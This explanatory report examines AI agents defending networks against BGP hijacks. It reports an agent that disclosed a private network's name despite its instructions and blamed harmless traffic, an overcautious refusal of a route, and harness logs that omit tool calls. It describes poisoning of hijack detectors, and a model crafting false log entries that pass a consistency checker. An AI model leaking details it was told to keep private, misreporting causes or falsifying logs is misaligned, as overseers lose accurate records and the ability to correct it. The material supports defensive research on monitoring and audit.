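*Instantiating the Knowledge Plane* (Pereira, Sherry and Thaker, 2026), presented at the HotNets networking workshop in November, describes how AI agents running simulated networks responded to a copy of this hijack. The "Knowledge Plane" is a 2003 proposal for intelligent agents in different networks to share what they know and solve problems together. Engineers still do most of this work by phone.

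Each simulated network had an agent as its administrator. The agent fully controlled its own machine and knew its immediate neighbours but could not see the rest of the network. A short prompt gave it the organisation's aims and policies without mentioning an attack. It had three tools, for running a command, sending a neighbour a message in ordinary language, and waiting for a message. The agent had to give a written reason for every tool call, and the researchers relied on these reasons to explain what the agents did.

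In the replay, a small network called LegitAS announced a block of Amazon's addresses. As in 2022, the route passed both the RPKI check and the check against routing registries. The researchers ran the test with four models. Qwen 2.5 72B took the Valid result as sufficient and installed the route. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and GLM 5.2 rejected it on three pieces of evidence:

1. Nobody had verified some of the registry entries behind the route. GPT 5.5 pointed out that they appeared only in AltDB, the registry that the real attacker had used.
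2. The route implied that a small network had a direct connection to Amazon and permission to carry its traffic, which was implausible.
3. Amazon's agent denied having authorised the registry entry that LegitAS relied on.

GPT 5.5 kept its existing route to the larger block, 44.192.0.0/16, and asked for stronger proof. This refusal did little harm because traffic could still reach Amazon.

Fixed rules could have covered the second and third points. An ASPA record from Amazon would have shown that LegitAS was not one of its providers, and LACNIC already advises carriers to call a customer's registered contact. The three models raised these points without a rule requiring them to.

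### How much the replay shows

Amazon's denial is good evidence only if it came from Amazon. The agents exchanged messages over a separate channel, but the paper describes no way to authenticate those messages, so a real attacker could have sent a confirmation in Amazon's name. The agents could also write only to their neighbours, so the networks relaying a reply from a more distant network could have changed it. Signed replies would fix this, but an address holder that can sign replies can also sign a tighter ROA.

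The test covered one scenario on a small network, and the paper does not give the number of repeat runs. The models may also have recognised the case, because the 2022 hijack is well documented and the replay kept Amazon and AltDB and used a similar address range.

More importantly, the researchers did not test a legitimate route that looked equally unusual. For example, when a customer is under attack, a company that filters malicious traffic may suddenly announce a small block of addresses inside the customer's larger one. An agent that rejected every unusual route would have passed the Celer Bridge test, but it would also have cut off that customer's protection.

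Another experiment in the same paper suggests that false alarms are a risk. A student could not reach a website because harmless requests from a network called EveLink had overloaded its server. GLM 5.2, which had correctly rejected the false Amazon route, mistook these requests for an attack. Its instructions did not let it change the firewall, so it asked another network for help and named EveLink, despite being told to keep such details private. EveLink stopped the requests, but the report to the student still blamed EveLink. Claude Opus 4.7 kept EveLink's name private but also attributed the overload to "external abuse".

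### Public records of routes

Monitoring starts from the records of route collectors, which Giaconia, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe in *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* The two best-known projects, RouteViews and RIPE RIS, run collectors around the world. Hundreds of networks send routes to these collectors as they would to a neighbour, but the collectors only record them. Anyone can follow the updates almost live or download the archives.

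An outsider can therefore reconstruct a hijack without anyone's permission. After the hijack of Softaculous's traffic in August 2026, Virtualizor used RIPE's records to trace the false route and count about 10,600 times it was withdrawn. The records can miss changes when a route is this unstable, and only the full snapshots RIPE takes every eight hours are completely reliable.

Monitoring also has to check for the right thing. BGPKIT's analyst at first missed months of the campaign against Chinese carriers by searching only for false origins. In the Softaculous case, the origin looked correct, but Madory argues that an alert should still have caught Hetzner's attention. A new link to Hetzner would not be remarkable by itself, because large networks often gain new peers, but most vantage points suddenly reached this /24 only through NexonHost, a relatively unknown hosting company. Three of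 the models noticed the same kind of implausibility in the Celer Bridge replay.

An odd route in a collector can also be a false alarm. In May 2026 a security researcher publicly accused a small network, AS202734, of hijacking 3,948 prefixes from Chinese carriers and cloud companies. Beecher (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the NANOG network operators' mailing list, pointed out that the routes had appeared on only one collector and that there was no sign of any other network receiving them. The network's operator, Jacob-Junqi Tian (2026), in *Re*, said a faulty filter had leaked 4,622 internal routes to the collector but none to the networks that carried his traffic. By then, according to the researcher, a hosting company had cut one of AS202734's connections.

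### How attackers can mislead a detector

Collectors record far more routes than people can read, so researchers have trained software to pick out the suspicious ones. One such detector, DFOH, looks for forged-origin hijacks, which usually place the attacker beside the rightful origin in the path and so create a link that nobody has seen before. DFOH compares links with about 300 days of history, then uses evidence such as the two networks' locations and their other connections to infer whether a new link is genuine.

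That history consists of unverified announcements, so an attacker can add to it. Giaconia and colleagues simulated attackers who first announced their own addresses with invented links in the path, choosing links that DFOH would probably accept. These announcements diverted nobody's traffic, so they were unlikely to draw complaints. Once the links were in DFOH's history, a later false link to the real target looked less unusual.

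In a simulation of 1,000 attackers, each with more than 80,000 possible targets, over 100 could hijack more than 80% of all other networks undetected after adding false links. About 400 could do so against fewer than 40%. Most attackers needed at most two false links. Specifically, 28% needed two, 14% needed one, and 15% needed none because DFOH already misjudged their hijacks.

BEAM, a second detector, scores how much each new path differs from the old one and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It keeps recalculating that threshold from recent scores. An attacker can therefore raise the threshold for the next period by announcing a series of changes that score just below it. For most of the five simulated attackers, ten such announcements raised the threshold by about 5% and let them hijack a further 10% of prefixes unnoticed.

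The researchers did not try this on the live internet, and they assumed that the false routes would reach the collectors. But the weakness is hard to remove, because a false link looks the same as a real one created by a new business agreement. BGP also has no message for announcing that a link is gone, so a detector has to guess how long to remember each link. Private monitoring helped little. When 1,000 randomly chosen networks checked for false links to themselves, they caught fewer than 3% of the false links. Even the best possible set of 1,000 networks caught only a little over 20%.

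Signed records could make the detectors' history more reliable. If a network has published its providers through ASPA, a detector could use that list to reject many invented links before learning from them.

### Who keeps a record of what agents do?

A false route has to spread to attract much traffic, and collectors can record it as it spreads, whereas a false approval only has to reach one agent. Messages between agents normally stay inside one company or pass between two, so no outsider can monitor them. The nearest equivalent to a route collector is the log each company keeps.

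The harness, the software that runs an agent, usually writes this log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, does not remove the need for that trust, because it can only show that nobody changed a log after the harness wrote it. When the researchers made a coding agent's harness falsify its own log, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others, all 28 logs passed the hash-chain check.

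They also tested whether readers could spot a false log. They made one careful change to each of 115 logs and showed the originals and the altered copies to separate readers.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models could name the software fault the agent had worked on. A log can therefore be useful even to a reader who cannot tell whether it is true.

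Adding a second record worked much better. From outside the harness, Dai and colleagues recorded its traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. Software compared this record with the harness's own log. In a test on runs driven by GPT-5.5, with the rules fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, had left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with the logs.

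The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the software would miss. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. After a one-line correction, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

These tests covered short coding tasks by single agents. A complete log of the payment example would show that the procurement agent reported the director's approval, but not whether the director gave it.

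### Receipts, registers and incident reports

When an agent deals with another company, neither side has to rely on the other's log if both sign a record of what they saw. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a log that nobody can rewrite undetected. A payment service could then prove to the agent's owner that the agent had sent $10,000, even if the agent's own log omitted the payment.

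Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, but Figuera measured this with a mock log, and no service had adopted the system. An owner who finds no receipt cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or the receipt is missing. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses that number the messages on each channel, including those between agents, so that an omission leaves a gap in the numbers. This does not help if agents use a channel that no witness covers.

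A public register of agents already exists on three blockchains, under the ERC-8004 protocol. Anyone can register an agent or review one. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the register's first months, up to 13 May 2026, in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. The register had more than 170,000 agents, but most entries were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description and at least one working service.

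The reviews were worse, with between 59% and 91% of reviewers showing signs of being fake accounts under common control. When Xiong and colleagues removed the reviews from these accounts, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no reviews left, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. The protocol forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can open another account. The typical cost of faking a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. An orchestrator that chose agents by these scores would have the same problem as DFOH, because an attacker can write part of the history that it relies on.

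Incident reports could at least let companies learn from each other's failures. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts and found no standard for reporting attacks on agents. It recommends recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated work to whom, and what agents told each other. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks developers to keep activity logs, system documents and information about tools so that investigators can use them.

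According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify entries for tool calls, memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually. Experts also warned that reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

Even good reporting does not fully cover failures that involve more than one company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, that some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach. Anyone could download the BGP routes from the campaign against Chinese carriers, but an investigator of a false approval among AI agents would have to ask each company for its logs.

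### When a model may overrule a rule

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and no argument can change it. But it covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw, and the origin check did not test whether LegitAS was a plausible route to Amazon. A model can notice an implausible route, but whether it does depends on the model, and Qwen accepted this one. An attacker can also persuade a model. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, a well-made forged correction convinced strong models in nearly every trial. In TrustFork, orchestrators often followed dangerous advice even after another agent had contradicted it.

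It is therefore safer to let a model add refusals to a rule than to let it make exceptions. An agent running a network could reject a suspicious Valid route but never accept an Invalid one. The accounts agent could hold a correctly signed payment because the supplier's bank details had changed the day before, but it could not release a payment without the director's signature. An attacker who persuaded either agent would gain only what the rule already permitted.

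However, an attacker could use the model's caution to block honest business. A forged warning about a supplier might be enough to stop payments to it, much as AS202734 lost a connection because of the mistaken accusation. The accounts agent should therefore delay a suspicious payment rather than cancel it, and ask the director through a channel that an impostor cannot use. But if it asks too often, the director might start to approve everything without looking.

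A network has less room for delay, since rejecting a genuine route can cut off a customer at once. Pereira and colleagues expect that giving every network on the internet a leading model would be far too expensive. An operator could use the model only for rare cases, such as when a new /24 inside a large company's block arrives through an unfamiliar network.
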